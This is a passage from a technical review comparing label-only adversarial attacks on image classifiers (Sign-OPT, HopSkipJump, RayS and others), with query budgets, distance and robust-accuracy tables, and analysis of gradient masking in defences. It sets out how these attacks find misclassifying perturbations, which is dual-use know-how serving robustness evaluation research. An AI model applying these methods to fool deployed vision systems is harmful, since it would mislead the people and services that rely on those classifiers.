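$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q$$

where η is the step length.

A sign carries less information than a slope, but the attacker can get far more signs than slopes from the same number of queries. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected cosine between the sign-based estimate and the true gradient of g. When the directions are mutually perpendicular, it is almost the same as for HopSkipJump's estimate with the same number of probes. For CIFAR-10 and 200 directions, it is 0.20. Twenty exact slopes, as in OPT,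 give about 0.08 and take more queries. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, 200 signs give only 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a convergence bound for Sign-OPT, but I don't think we can learn much from it about how the attack performs in practice. One of its terms is proportional to d/√Q, where d is again the number of values in the image, and doesn't shrink however long the attack runs. With 3,072 values and 200 directions, that term is 217 times an unspecified constant.

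### Three iterations in 1,000 queries

Only the 200 sign queries in this table are a fixed setting. The rest are my estimates.

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of 100 random starting directions | about 200, once |
| Find the signs for 200 directions | 200 per iteration |
| Choose a step length and measure the new distance | about 30 to 60 per iteration |

If the boundary has moved by less than 1%, measuring its distance takes about 15 queries, with two to bracket the boundary and about 13 to halve the interval down to the usual precision. Each trial step length may need its own measurement. At the start, measuring all 100 random directions in full would take more than 1,000 queries, but an implementation can reject most directions with one query each by testing whether the boundary is closer than the shortest distance found so far.

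That leaves about 800 of the first 1,000 queries, enough for three iterations. A budget of 5,000 queries allows about 20 iterations, and 10,000 allows about 40. HopSkipJump makes five rougher estimates in its first 1,000 queries because it begins with 100 probes instead of 200.

### Distances on standard networks

The Sign-OPT paper tests only standard networks, on 100 images per dataset, and its table begins at 4,000 queries. On a small CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% clean accuracy, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.26 after 4,000 queries, 0.16 after 8,000 and 0.13 after 12,000. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the success rates were 73%, 90% and 95%, which correspond to measured accuracies of about 22%, 8% and 4%.

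Cheng and colleagues describe Sign-OPT's final distance as better than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they measured at 0.25. The OPT paper had reported 0.10 for the same white-box attack on what appears to be the same network, after tuning one of the attack's parameters separately for every image. Sign-OPT's distance is worse than that. Different samples of 100 images could explain some of the gap between 0.10 and 0.25, but hardly all of it.

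*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is the best source for smaller query budgets. Its Tangent Attack changes the direction of HopSkipJump's step. The attack constructs a virtual hemisphere around the current boundary point, on the misclassified side, and moves to the point where a line from the original image is tangent to the hemisphere. If the boundary is flat, this line crosses the boundary closer to the original image than a line through any other point of the hemisphere. A second version uses half an ellipsoid to handle curved boundaries.

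These are the median ℓ2 distances on a standard 28-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, over 1,000 correctly classified images:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.90 | 3.33 | 3.17 | 0.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Tangent Attack | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Sign-OPT starts well behind HopSkipJump and finishes slightly ahead. The Sign-OPT paper describes the same pattern. The tangent step adds almost nothing on this network.

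ImageNet is much harder at these budgets. On a standard ResNet-101, Sign-OPT's median distance was 35.1 after 1,000 queries and 5.0 after 10,000. HopSkipJump's medians were 25.0 and 3.2. The Sign-OPT paper counts an attack on ImageNet as successful if the ℓ2 distance is within 3.0, so both attacks would fail on more than half of the images after 10,000 queries. The network's only protection is the number of pixels. With 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 90% of images for a standard ResNet-50 at the same limit.

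Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, tried to speed up Sign-OPT with momentum. Their ARS-OPT keeps a second direction that accumulates past moves. It estimates the gradient at a point between that direction and the current one, then updates both. The paper also has versions that borrow gradients from a substitute network, but the rows below need no substitute. They give mean ℓ2 distances on two standard ImageNet networks:

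| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT, random directions from a 56 × 56 grid | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

Momentum helps on the Swin Transformer but makes little difference on Inception-v4. Drawing the random directions from a coarse grid helps far more, because it cuts the number of dimensions from 268,203 to 9,408 on Inception-v4. The paper's proof that ARS-OPT converges faster than Sign-OPT assumes that g is convex, and the convergence rate matters little for an attack that stops after three iterations.

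Small gaps in these tables may not be reliable, because papers report different distances for the same attack. Ma and colleagues, in the Tangent Attack paper, measured a mean distance of 8.9 for HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries, while Xu and colleagues measured 11.7.

### Adversarially trained networks

The OPT and Sign-OPT papers include no tests on adversarially trained networks. The Tangent Attack and ARS-OPT papers do, but they plot the ℓ2 results as curves, from which readers can rank the attacks but not get exact distances.

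On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the ellipsoid version of Tangent Attack did about as well as HopSkipJump. On public adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, HopSkipJump beat both versions of Tangent Attack. Ma and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet networks have extremely curved decision boundaries, which would break the tangent step's assumption that the boundary is flat. If so, an attack that relies on this assumption is weaker against these adversarially trained networks and makes the training look more effective than it is.

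Xu and colleagues report that their methods did best on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including one trained with MIMIR, a recent method. One of the methods in that comparison used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a substitute model, so the result is only partly due to momentum.

The Tangent Attack paper gives exact figures for ℓ∞ distance, from separate runs in which each attack was set to minimize it. The figures are means on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with an extra penalty term in the loss.

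| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyramidNet-272 | HopSkipJump | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Standard PyramidNet-272 | Sign-OPT | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 0.145 | 0.121 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Sign-OPT | 0.519 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.243 |
| TRADES ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 0.162 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.090 |
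| TRADES ResNet-50 | Sign-OPT | 0.562 | 0.419 | 0.304 | 0.257 |

HopSkipJump's mean distance on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 2.6 times that on the standard PyramidNet at 1,000 queries, and 6.8 times at 10,000. Some of this difference may come from the models' different architectures.

Sign-OPT looks ineffective on the adversarially trained network, where its mean distance after 10,000 queries is almost eight times the usual limit. On the standard PyramidNet, it had caught up with HopSkipJump in ℓ2 by 10,000 queries, when their mean distances were 0.226 and 0.227. In the ℓ∞ runs on that network, Sign-OPT's distance after the same number of queries was four times HopSkipJump's.

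### Equal in ℓ2, unequal in ℓ∞

Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image can both have an ℓ2 length of 0.5 even if one is spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values and the other is confined to a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, which has 48 values.

| | Change to each affected value | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ size | Within ℓ∞ 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.5/√3072 = 0.009 (2.3 steps out of 255) | 0.5 | 0.009 | yes |
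| One patch | 0.5/√48 = 0.072 (18.4 steps) | 0.5 | 0.072 | no |

An attack that minimises ℓ2 distance does not favour the even change, and it can return the patch when only the even change would count as a success at ℓ∞ 8/255. Suppose the patch fools the network at length 0.5, and an even change fools it only at length 1.5. The attack returns the patch, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, even though the even change moves each value by 0.027, or 6.9 steps, and stays within it.

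To see why, suppose the boundary is flat and the network errs once w·δ reaches m, where w is perpendicular to the boundary and δ is the change to the image. The smallest δ in ℓ2 is proportional to w, so it changes some pixel values much more than others. The smallest δ in ℓ∞ changes every value by the same amount, m/‖w‖₁, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w. If the entries of w look like Gaussian draws, the best ℓ2 change has an ℓ∞ size about three times the minimum. The ratio is larger if w has a few very large entries.

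HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version takes the sign of every entry of its estimate, so each update changes every pixel value by the same amount. The "sign" in Sign-OPT is the sign of one answer about one random direction, and the update is still a sum of Gaussian vectors, whose entries differ in size. Cheng and colleagues tried taking the sign of the whole update, but it converged more slowly in their ℓ2 experiments. Because Sign-OPT's updates are uneven, measuring its distance in ℓ∞ doesn't make it a good ℓ∞ attack. This mismatch probably explains much of the 85.1% accuracy that one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps under Sign-OPT in the RayS experiments.

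Tangent Attack has a milder version of the same problem. The tangent line leads to the nearest crossing in ℓ2, which may not be the nearest in ℓ∞. In the ℓ∞ runs, the attack did no better than HopSkipJump on most networks, and it did worse on Inception-v4, with a mean distance of 0.062 after 10,000 queries compared with HopSkipJump's 0.048.

On CIFAR-10, a change with an ℓ2 distance below 0.031 is always within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and one with a distance greater than 1.74 is always outside it. Most of the CIFAR-10 medians above lie between those values, where the ℓ2 distance alone is not enough to tell whether a change is within the limit.

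### What a distance curve adds

A plot of median distance against queries shows how many queries an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate at any ε, because half the attacks have succeeded once the median falls to ε. On the standard Wide ResNet, at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, HopSkipJump reaches that rate between 1,000 and 2,000 queries and Sign-OPT between 2,000 and 5,000. Measuring accuracy only at 2,000 queries would make HopSkipJump look fairly effective and Sign-OPT fairly weak, even though Sign-OPT reaches the same success rate by 5,000 queries.

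The curve also shows whether an attack has converged. Between 8,000 and 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's mean ℓ∞ distance on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 0.080 to 0.075. It was still falling, so the boundary is closer than 0.075 on average, by an unknown amount. AutoAttack breaks about half of the correctly classified images within 0.031 on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. The networks differ, and a mean can be well above a median, but HopSkipJump's mean distance is probably still far above the true mean distance to the boundary.

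Which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the query budget, so measuring distance at a single budget can be misleading. Feature Scatter is a defence that creates its training images without using their labels. After 300 queries, HopSkipJump's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.202 on a Feature Scatter network and 0.181 on the adversarially trained one, so Feature Scatter looked slightly more robust. After 10,000 queries the distances were 0.042 and 0.075, which reversed the ranking.

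Accuracy at one ε is particularly uninformative when ε is far from the distances an attack reaches. Xu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model, trained on images and their captions without adversarial training. They counted an attack as successful if its ℓ2 distance was at most 12.3, equivalent to changing every value by about 8/255. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's success rate rose only from 15.2% to 19.4%, while its mean distance fell from 49.4 to 35.7. With the same budget, ARS-OPT reached 30.7%, and a version with two substitute networks reached 78.8%, so adversarial examples within the limit exist for most of these images. Judged by Sign-OPT alone, the model's accuracy of about 80% after 10,000 queries could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defence.

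The mean distance can also mislead. On GDAS, a standard CIFAR-10 network, Sign-OPT's ℓ2 distance after 5,000 queries had a mean of 1.35 and a median of 0.30, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for HopSkipJump. Sign-OPT's mean is about five times HopSkipJump's, but its median is only about 30% higher. A minority of images raised Sign-OPT's mean. Its adversarial examples for them were still very far from the originals, perhaps because none of its random starting directions was good.

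## RayS on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks

Sign-OPT does poorly in ℓ∞ because its directions change some colour values much more than others. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) avoids this by allowing only directions that change every value by the same amount. Like OPT, it looks for the direction in which the smallest change makes the network misclassify the image. But it doesn't estimate a gradient, and the query budget is its only setting to tune.

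### Searching over signs

RayS minimises OPT's function g(θ), but only over directions $\theta \in \{-1,+1\}^d$, where d is the number of colour values. Each entry of θ determines whether to increase or decrease one value. All values change by the same amount, the ℓ∞ distance, unless they reach 0 or 1 first.

Chen and Gu justify the restriction partly by citing *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon et al., 2019), which found that when PGD converges on CIFAR-10, it has changed most values by the full ε, up or down. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because PGD moves every value by equal steps and so tends to reach the full ε anyway. A better reason is that the smallest ℓ∞ change that crosses a flat boundary also moves every value by the same amount, up or down.

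A CIFAR-10 image still has 2³⁰⁷² possible directions. RayS starts with one and improves it by repeating three steps:

1. Flip the signs in one block of the best direction so far.
2. Make Sign-OPT's one-query check, at the *old* best distance in the *new* direction. If the network gives the correct class, discard the new direction.
3. If the network is wrong, keep the new direction and find its boundary by binary search between zero and the old best distance.

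Sign-OPT treats the answer as one vote among 200, whereas RayS acts on it at once.

The paper's pseudocode keeps the wrong half of the interval at each step of the binary search, but Chen and Gu's released code keeps the correct half.

RayS starts with the whole image as one block, then divides it into halves, quarters, and so on down to single values. Large blocks work because neighbouring values often need to change in the same direction.

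### An example with four pixels

Take an image of four grey pixels, each with the value 0.5. Suppose the network answers "cat" until

$$-5\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 2\delta_3 + 3\delta_4 \geq 1.05$$

where δ₁ to δ₄ are the changes to the pixels. The attacker doesn't know this rule. Darkening all four pixels equally fools the network at a distance of 0.35, because the left side is then 3 × 0.35 = 1.05.

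Flipping the second half gives the direction (−, −, +, +). RayS submits the image at distance 0.35 in this direction. The left side is 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, so the network misclassifies the image and the direction passes. The binary search then tries 0.175 (still "cat"), 0.2625 (wrong) and 0.21875 (wrong), and converges to 0.21.

The full run looks like this:

| Block flipped | Direction tried | Answer to the check | Best distance afterwards |
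|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels | − − − − | wrong class | 0.35 |
| First half | + + − − | "cat" | 0.35 |
| Second half | − − + + | wrong class | 0.21 |
| Pixel 1 | + − + + | "cat" | 0.21 |
| Pixel 2 | − + + + | wrong class | 0.15 |
| Pixel 3 | − + − + | wrong class | 0.095 |
| Pixel 4 | − + − − | "cat" | 0.095 |

The final direction is the best of all 16. The search always finds the best direction if the boundary is flat and no pixel hits 0 or 1, because flipping a block helps exactly when that block was, overall, moving the image away from the boundary. Real boundaries curve, and for those Chen and Gu prove only that the version that flips one value at a time, given enough queries, ends at a local optimum, where no single flip brings the boundary closer.

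### How far the queries go

RayS uses one query to reject a flip. On CIFAR-10, accepting one takes about 12 queries once the best distance is near 0.031, because the released code runs the binary search to a precision of about 1/200 of a brightness level. If RayS accepts 30 to 50 flips in the first 1,000 queries, it has reached blocks of 6 to 12 values by then. It needs to try 6,655 flips to go through every block size down to single values.

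The first direction only has to lead to some wrong class, which is easy. Finding one that leads to a particular wrong class is harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took sign directions from images outside the chosen class and followed them as far as valid pixel values allowed. Only 21% of these directions reached the chosen class on CIFAR-10, and 0.5% on ImageNet. Their attack finds a better starting direction and then runs the RayS search from there. RayS itself had no consistent advantage over other attacks in this targeted setting, so the results below apply only to attackers who will accept any error.

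### The standard network

Chen and Gu first attacked 1,000 correctly classified images on a small standard CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% clean accuracy, at ε = 0.031:

| Attack | Success rate within 10,000 queries | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0% | 1,531 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 1,649 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 714 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 343.5 |

White-box PGD succeeded on every image. With 10,000 queries, RayS and HopSkipJump did nearly as well, reducing the network's measured accuracy to about 0.2%. With only 343 queries, RayS would have broken half of the images, and the network would have appeared to have about 41% robust accuracy. Sign-OPT left accuracy at about 33% even after 10,000 queries.

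### The two adversarially trained networks

For the next experiment, Chen and Gu raised the budget to 40,000 queries and used 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They attacked two Wide ResNets, one trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training and the other with TRADES. The PGD-trained network is a retrained copy, not the one Mądry's group published.

The CW attack in this table is PGD with a different loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It is not the slower Carlini–Wagner attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. SignHunter, like Square Attack, uses the class scores.

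| Attack | Access | PGD-trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| RayS | labels | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Square Attack | scores | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SignHunter | scores | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| CW, 20 steps | white-box | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | white-box | 50.6% | 56.3% |
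| CW, 100 steps | white-box | 51.5% | 55.3% |

Sign-OPT barely affects either network. With the same access, RayS lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 31 points more than Sign-OPT does and comes within 3.4 points of the best white-box result. On the TRADES network, it comes within 2 points.

HopSkipJump also ranks the two networks incorrectly. The TRADES network is more accurate under every white-box attack in the table, by 3.8 to 5.7 points, and under RayS, by 3.3 points. Under HopSkipJump, the PGD-trained network is more accurate by 5.2 points. With 1,000 images, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

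### Average decision boundary distance

Chen and Gu also report what they call the average decision boundary distance, the mean ℓ∞ distance from *all* test images to their nearest decision boundaries. Many papers average only over successful adversarial examples, which by definition lie within ε, so their average leaves out images whose boundary is further away.

| Attack | PGD-trained | TRADES |
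|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| RayS | 0.038 | 0.040 |

These averages are upper bounds on the true average. RayS's lower average shows that HopSkipJump's average for the PGD-trained network is at least 58% too high.

The released RayS code includes images that the network misclassifies before the attack when it averages distances, normally with a distance of almost zero. A network can therefore score worse just because its clean accuracy is lower. Dividing the average by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this and gives 0.043 for the PGD-trained network and 0.047 for the TRADES network.

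Both average distances are above ε, yet RayS breaks more than a third of the correctly classified images within ε on the PGD-trained network and about a third on TRADES. Distances vary a lot from image to image, so the average can't replace accuracy at a stated ε. HopSkipJump's results also show this, since TRADES has a larger average distance than the PGD-trained network but lower accuracy.

Chen and Gu describe the measure as valid only for hard-label attacks, which seems too narrow. PGD can't provide it because it searches for any error within ε, but FAB, one of the white-box attacks in AutoAttack, could provide it because it minimises distance.

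### Compared with AutoAttack

AutoAttack is stronger than the white-box attacks in Chen and Gu's table. For TRADES, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε of 0.031, and 84.92% clean accuracy on the full test set. Chen and Gu's clean accuracy differs by half a point, which is well within the sampling error of 1,000 images, so both papers probably tested the same network.

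The PGD-trained network is harder to assess because AutoAttack's 44.04% was measured on the original network from Mądry's group. The retrained copy appears neither in Croce and Hein's results nor on the RobustBench leaderboard, and subtracting 44.04% from its 54.0% would mix two networks. The copy's lowest measured accuracy is 50.6%, under PGD, so each attack overstates its robust accuracy by at least the gap between that attack's figure and 50.6%. AutoAttack measured 3.0 points less than the accuracy previously reported for the original network, and 3.2 less than 100-step PGD on TRADES. A similar drop from 50.6% would put the retrained network at roughly 47.5%.

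| Attack | Overstatement, retrained network, at least | Overstatement, retrained network, estimated | Overstatement, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.5 points | about 37 | 30.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 26.2 | about 29 | 18.5 |
| RayS | 3.4 | about 6 | 4.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0 | about 3 | 3.2 |
| CW, 100 steps | 0.9 | about 4 | 2.2 |

Chen and Gu later ran RayS on the original network too, and list the result with their code. The network has 87.1% clean accuracy, 50.7% accuracy under RayS and an average boundary distance of 0.0344. RayS overstates its robustness by 6.7 points compared with AutoAttack, though up to about half a point of that may come from AutoAttack's slightly larger limit (8/255 instead of 0.031).

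That list allows a wider comparison. Eleven of its adversarially trained networks, including the original PGD-trained network and TRADES, also have AutoAttack results from Croce and Hein or RobustBench. RayS's accuracy is higher for all eleven, by 4.0 to 6.9 points and by 5.5 on average. The ranking is almost identical, with only one pair of neighbours changing places, and RayS separates those two by just 0.1 points. (Chen and Gu say that the list covers all 10,000 test images, though its TRADES row repeats the 1,000-image figures from the paper.)

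At 40,000 queries, RayS overestimates the robust accuracy of each of these networks by a few percentage points but compares them quite accurately. Three other defences in the RayS paper, which had looked stronger under PGD, do not fit this pattern.

### Where the curve levels off

Forty thousand queries per image is a lot for a hard-label attack. Chen and Gu plot accuracy against RayS iterations and find that it stabilizes after around 10,000. Each iteration is one flip, so the curve levels off at around 10,000 queries at the earliest, and later for images on which many flips succeed. This timing makes sense because RayS finishes its first pass over single values after 6,655 flips and its second after 9,727, by which time few useful flips should remain.

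For smaller budgets, the best figures come from Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*. They ran the ℓ∞ versions of the attacks at ε = 0.031 on 100 CIFAR-10 images, against the original network from Mądry's group and a standard network. These are the success rates:

| Network | Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | RayS | 98% | 100% | 100% |
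| Standard | HopSkipJump | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Sign-OPT | 52% | 71% | 79% |
| Adversarially trained | RayS | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| Adversarially trained | HopSkipJump | 15% | 26% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained | Sign-OPT | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The networks almost certainly classified all the images correctly before the attacks. If the sample had included the usual 13% of errors and counted them as successes, Sign-OPT could not have succeeded only 2% of the time. The adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 87.1%, so RayS's success rates would then correspond to accuracies of about 58%, 56% and 53%. Chen and Gu's figure of 50.7% at 40,000 queries fits this downward trend, although each of the earlier figures has a standard error of about 4 points.

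RayS makes most of its progress on this network in the first 4,000 queries. At that point it has broken about two thirds as many images as AutoAttack, and the accuracy it measures is still about 14 points too high. Increasing the budget to 40,000 queries roughly halves that error.

The standard network's accuracy falls much faster, which affects the comparison between the two. The standard network uses the code that Cheng and colleagues released with Sign-OPT, so its clean accuracy should be close to the 82.5% they reported. On that assumption, the accuracies are:

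| Attack and budget | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, 4,000 queries | 2% | 58% | 57 points |
| HopSkipJump, 4,000 | 10% | 74% | 64 |
| Sign-OPT, 4,000 | 40% | 85% | 46 |
| RayS, 14,000 | 0% | 53% | 53 |
| HopSkipJump, 14,000 | 0% | 64% | 64 |
| Sign-OPT, 14,000 | 17% | 85% | 67 |

White-box attacks reduce standard networks like this one to about 0% accuracy, and AutoAttack leaves the adversarially trained network at 44%, so the reference difference in accuracy is about 44 points. Every row overstates this difference. Sign-OPT at 4,000 queries comes closest, but only because it overstates both accuracies by about 40 points and the errors cancel. With more queries, its estimate of the difference gets worse, because the standard network's accuracy falls while the adversarially trained network's hardly changes.

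After 4,000 queries, RayS's average distance was 0.05 on the adversarially trained network and 0.01 on the standard one. Garcia and colleagues round these distances to two decimals, so the ratio could be anything from 3 to 11, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate of the robustness gain.

### Why the attack matters more than the access

PGD has the exact gradient, but its steps use only the sign of each entry, or 3,072 signs for a CIFAR-10 image. RayS searches for a similar set of signs by trial, and with 40,000 queries it has about 13 for each value in the image. PGD needs far fewer queries, only 100 gradients, but with enough queries an attacker who sees only labels can recover most of the same information. This suggests that the gap between the two attacks should widen on larger images, where the same number of queries has to cover many more signs.

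HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version also moves every value by the same amount, so its weakness is in estimating the signs rather than in the shape of its steps. On a flat boundary, its first estimate, from 100 probes, would get only about 55% of the signs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Near the end of a 40,000-query run, it uses about 820 probes per estimate, which raises the share to about 62%. RayS doesn't estimate thousands of signs at once. It tests one block at a time and keeps a flip only if it shortens the distance to the boundary.

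Garcia and colleagues' experiments show how much the blocks matter. They changed HopSkipJump to search on a 16 × 16 grid and enlarge the result to full size, which reduces the number of unknowns from 3,072 to 768. On the adversarially trained network, HopSkipJump's success rate at 4,000 queries rose from 15% to 25%, closing more than half the gap to RayS's 33%. On the standard network, it fell from 88% to 82%. Moving RayS to smaller blocks sooner, or keeping it on larger ones for longer, made almost no difference on the adversarially trained network. They tested only 100 images, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

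Part of the gap between RayS and HopSkipJump may also come from how HopSkipJump was run. In Chen and Gu's experiment, it succeeded on only 12% of the correctly classified images on the retrained network with 40,000 queries. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, it succeeded on 27% on the original network with 14,000 queries. The original network is slightly easier to attack, but RayS's success rates on the two networks differ by only about 4 percentage points, and sampling error probably doesn't explain the rest of the difference. Chen and Gu used the settings from the HopSkipJump paper, so the cause is unclear. The 76.8% in their table may well be higher than a good run of HopSkipJump would give.

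Even on Garcia and colleagues' more favourable figures, HopSkipJump leaves the original network at about 64% accuracy after 14,000 queries, 10 points higher than RayS does with the same number. Among later attacks, *GuidedRay* uses the RayS search unchanged, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adopts the same objective over the same set of directions.

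## Three defences that did better against gradient attacks than against label-only attacks

On the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, the best white-box attacks were a few points ahead of RayS. Chen and Gu used the same set-up, with at most 40,000 queries per image, to attack three newer defences whose developers had reported higher robust accuracy than TRADES. On these, RayS broke many images that the white-box attacks had missed.

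| Attack | Access | Sensible Adversarial Training | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | white-box | 60.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| SignHunter | scores | 61.9% | 67.3% | 73.6% |
| CW, 100 steps | white-box | 57.9% | 54.8% | 68.9% |
| Square Attack | scores | 58.2% | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |
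| HopSkipJump | labels | 66.6% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| RayS | labels | 42.5% | 44.5% | 46.9% |

Under PGD, all three networks kept more accuracy than TRADES (56.3%), but under RayS they kept less than even the PGD-trained network (54.0%).

### How the three networks are trained

Sensible Adversarial Training limits how difficult a training image can become. It perturbs the image step by step, as PGD does, but stops once the loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class falls to 0.7.

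In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) made the training images without using labels, because they worried that a perturbation computed from the label can reveal it and the network then learns to classify the perturbation instead of the picture. Their method changes the pixels in a batch of images so that the network's internal features for the altered batch are as far as possible from those for the original batch. The distance between the batches is the smallest total difference that can be achieved by matching one set of features to the other. The network then trains on the altered images with smoothed labels. At Zhang and Wang's setting, a smoothed label for a cat assigns about half the probability to "cat" and divides the rest among the other classes.

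Adversarial Interpolation generates its training images by interpolation and alters their labels too, which also has a smoothing effect.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients don't guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. In the simplest case the gradient vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein tested another network with vanishing gradients, which had 81.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was still 79.7% under their PGD variant with cross-entropy loss, but fell to 41.2% when the loss was a ratio of score differences. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made cross-entropy PGD much more effective.

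The three defences have a less obvious problem than zero gradients. PGD makes progress against them, but often in a poor direction. It can't maximise the number of errors directly, so it maximises a surrogate loss. Chen and Gu point out that a surrogate can have the same value for two images even when one is much closer to being misclassified. Suppose the network gives the correct class, "cat", a probability of 40% on both images. On the first, "dog" has 39%, and on the second, the nine wrong classes have 6.7% each. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the 40%, so it is the same for both, although the first image is much closer to being classified as a dog.

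The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows what this does to an attack:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class i, $p_i$ is the corresponding probability, and y is the correct class. The correct class's score appears in every term of the sum, while each wrong class's score appears in only one. If the nine wrong classes are equally likely, the correct class has nine times the weight of any one of them. The attack is then aimed mostly at lowering the score for "cat" and hardly at all at raising the score for any particular alternative. Label smoothing trains a network towards this even spread of probability over the wrong classes.

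The CW attack avoids that problem by maximising the margin loss, $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class score and $z_y$ is the correct-class score, but it can still move the input in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input value x that starts at 0 and may move to anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right lowers both scores, but the correct-class score has the steeper slope at the start, so it falls faster and the margin loss rises. The attack therefore moves x to 2, where the network is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, where the wrong-class score has risen above the correct one.

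Something similar happens in the real networks. Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with each term of the loss separately. Raising $z_{\max}$ alone worked less well than using the full margin on an ordinary adversarially trained network, as expected when an attack ignores half of the loss, but it worked better on all three defences. For one image on the Adversarial Interpolation network, the attack could succeed only by *increasing* the score of the correct class.

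They also tested label smoothing by training the same Wide ResNet with and without it. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9% for a network trained on ordinary images, and from 45.3% to 51.2% for an adversarially trained one. These gains were entirely due to masking. Their own attack uses one term of the margin for its first 20 steps and both terms for the next 80. Under that attack, smoothing made no difference to the first network's accuracy and lowered the second's from 44.7% to 44.5%.

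Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because PGD overstates the robustness of the three defences by much more than 6 points, and Sensible Adversarial Training doesn't smooth its labels. Ma and colleagues conjecture that stopping at a probability threshold has an effect similar to smoothing.

### Is boundary distance a better guide?

Chen and Gu argue that RayS succeeds because it compares candidate directions by their distance to the decision boundary. The direction with the nearer error is better, and the attack needs no surrogate loss.

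Their own results are good evidence that the loss is the cause. Accuracy under PGD and SignHunter, which both use cross-entropy, differs by no more than about 3 points on every network in the table above. Under CW and Square Attack, which both use the margin, it differs by no more than half a point. The first attack in each pair uses gradients and the second uses only class scores, so access to gradients made little difference.

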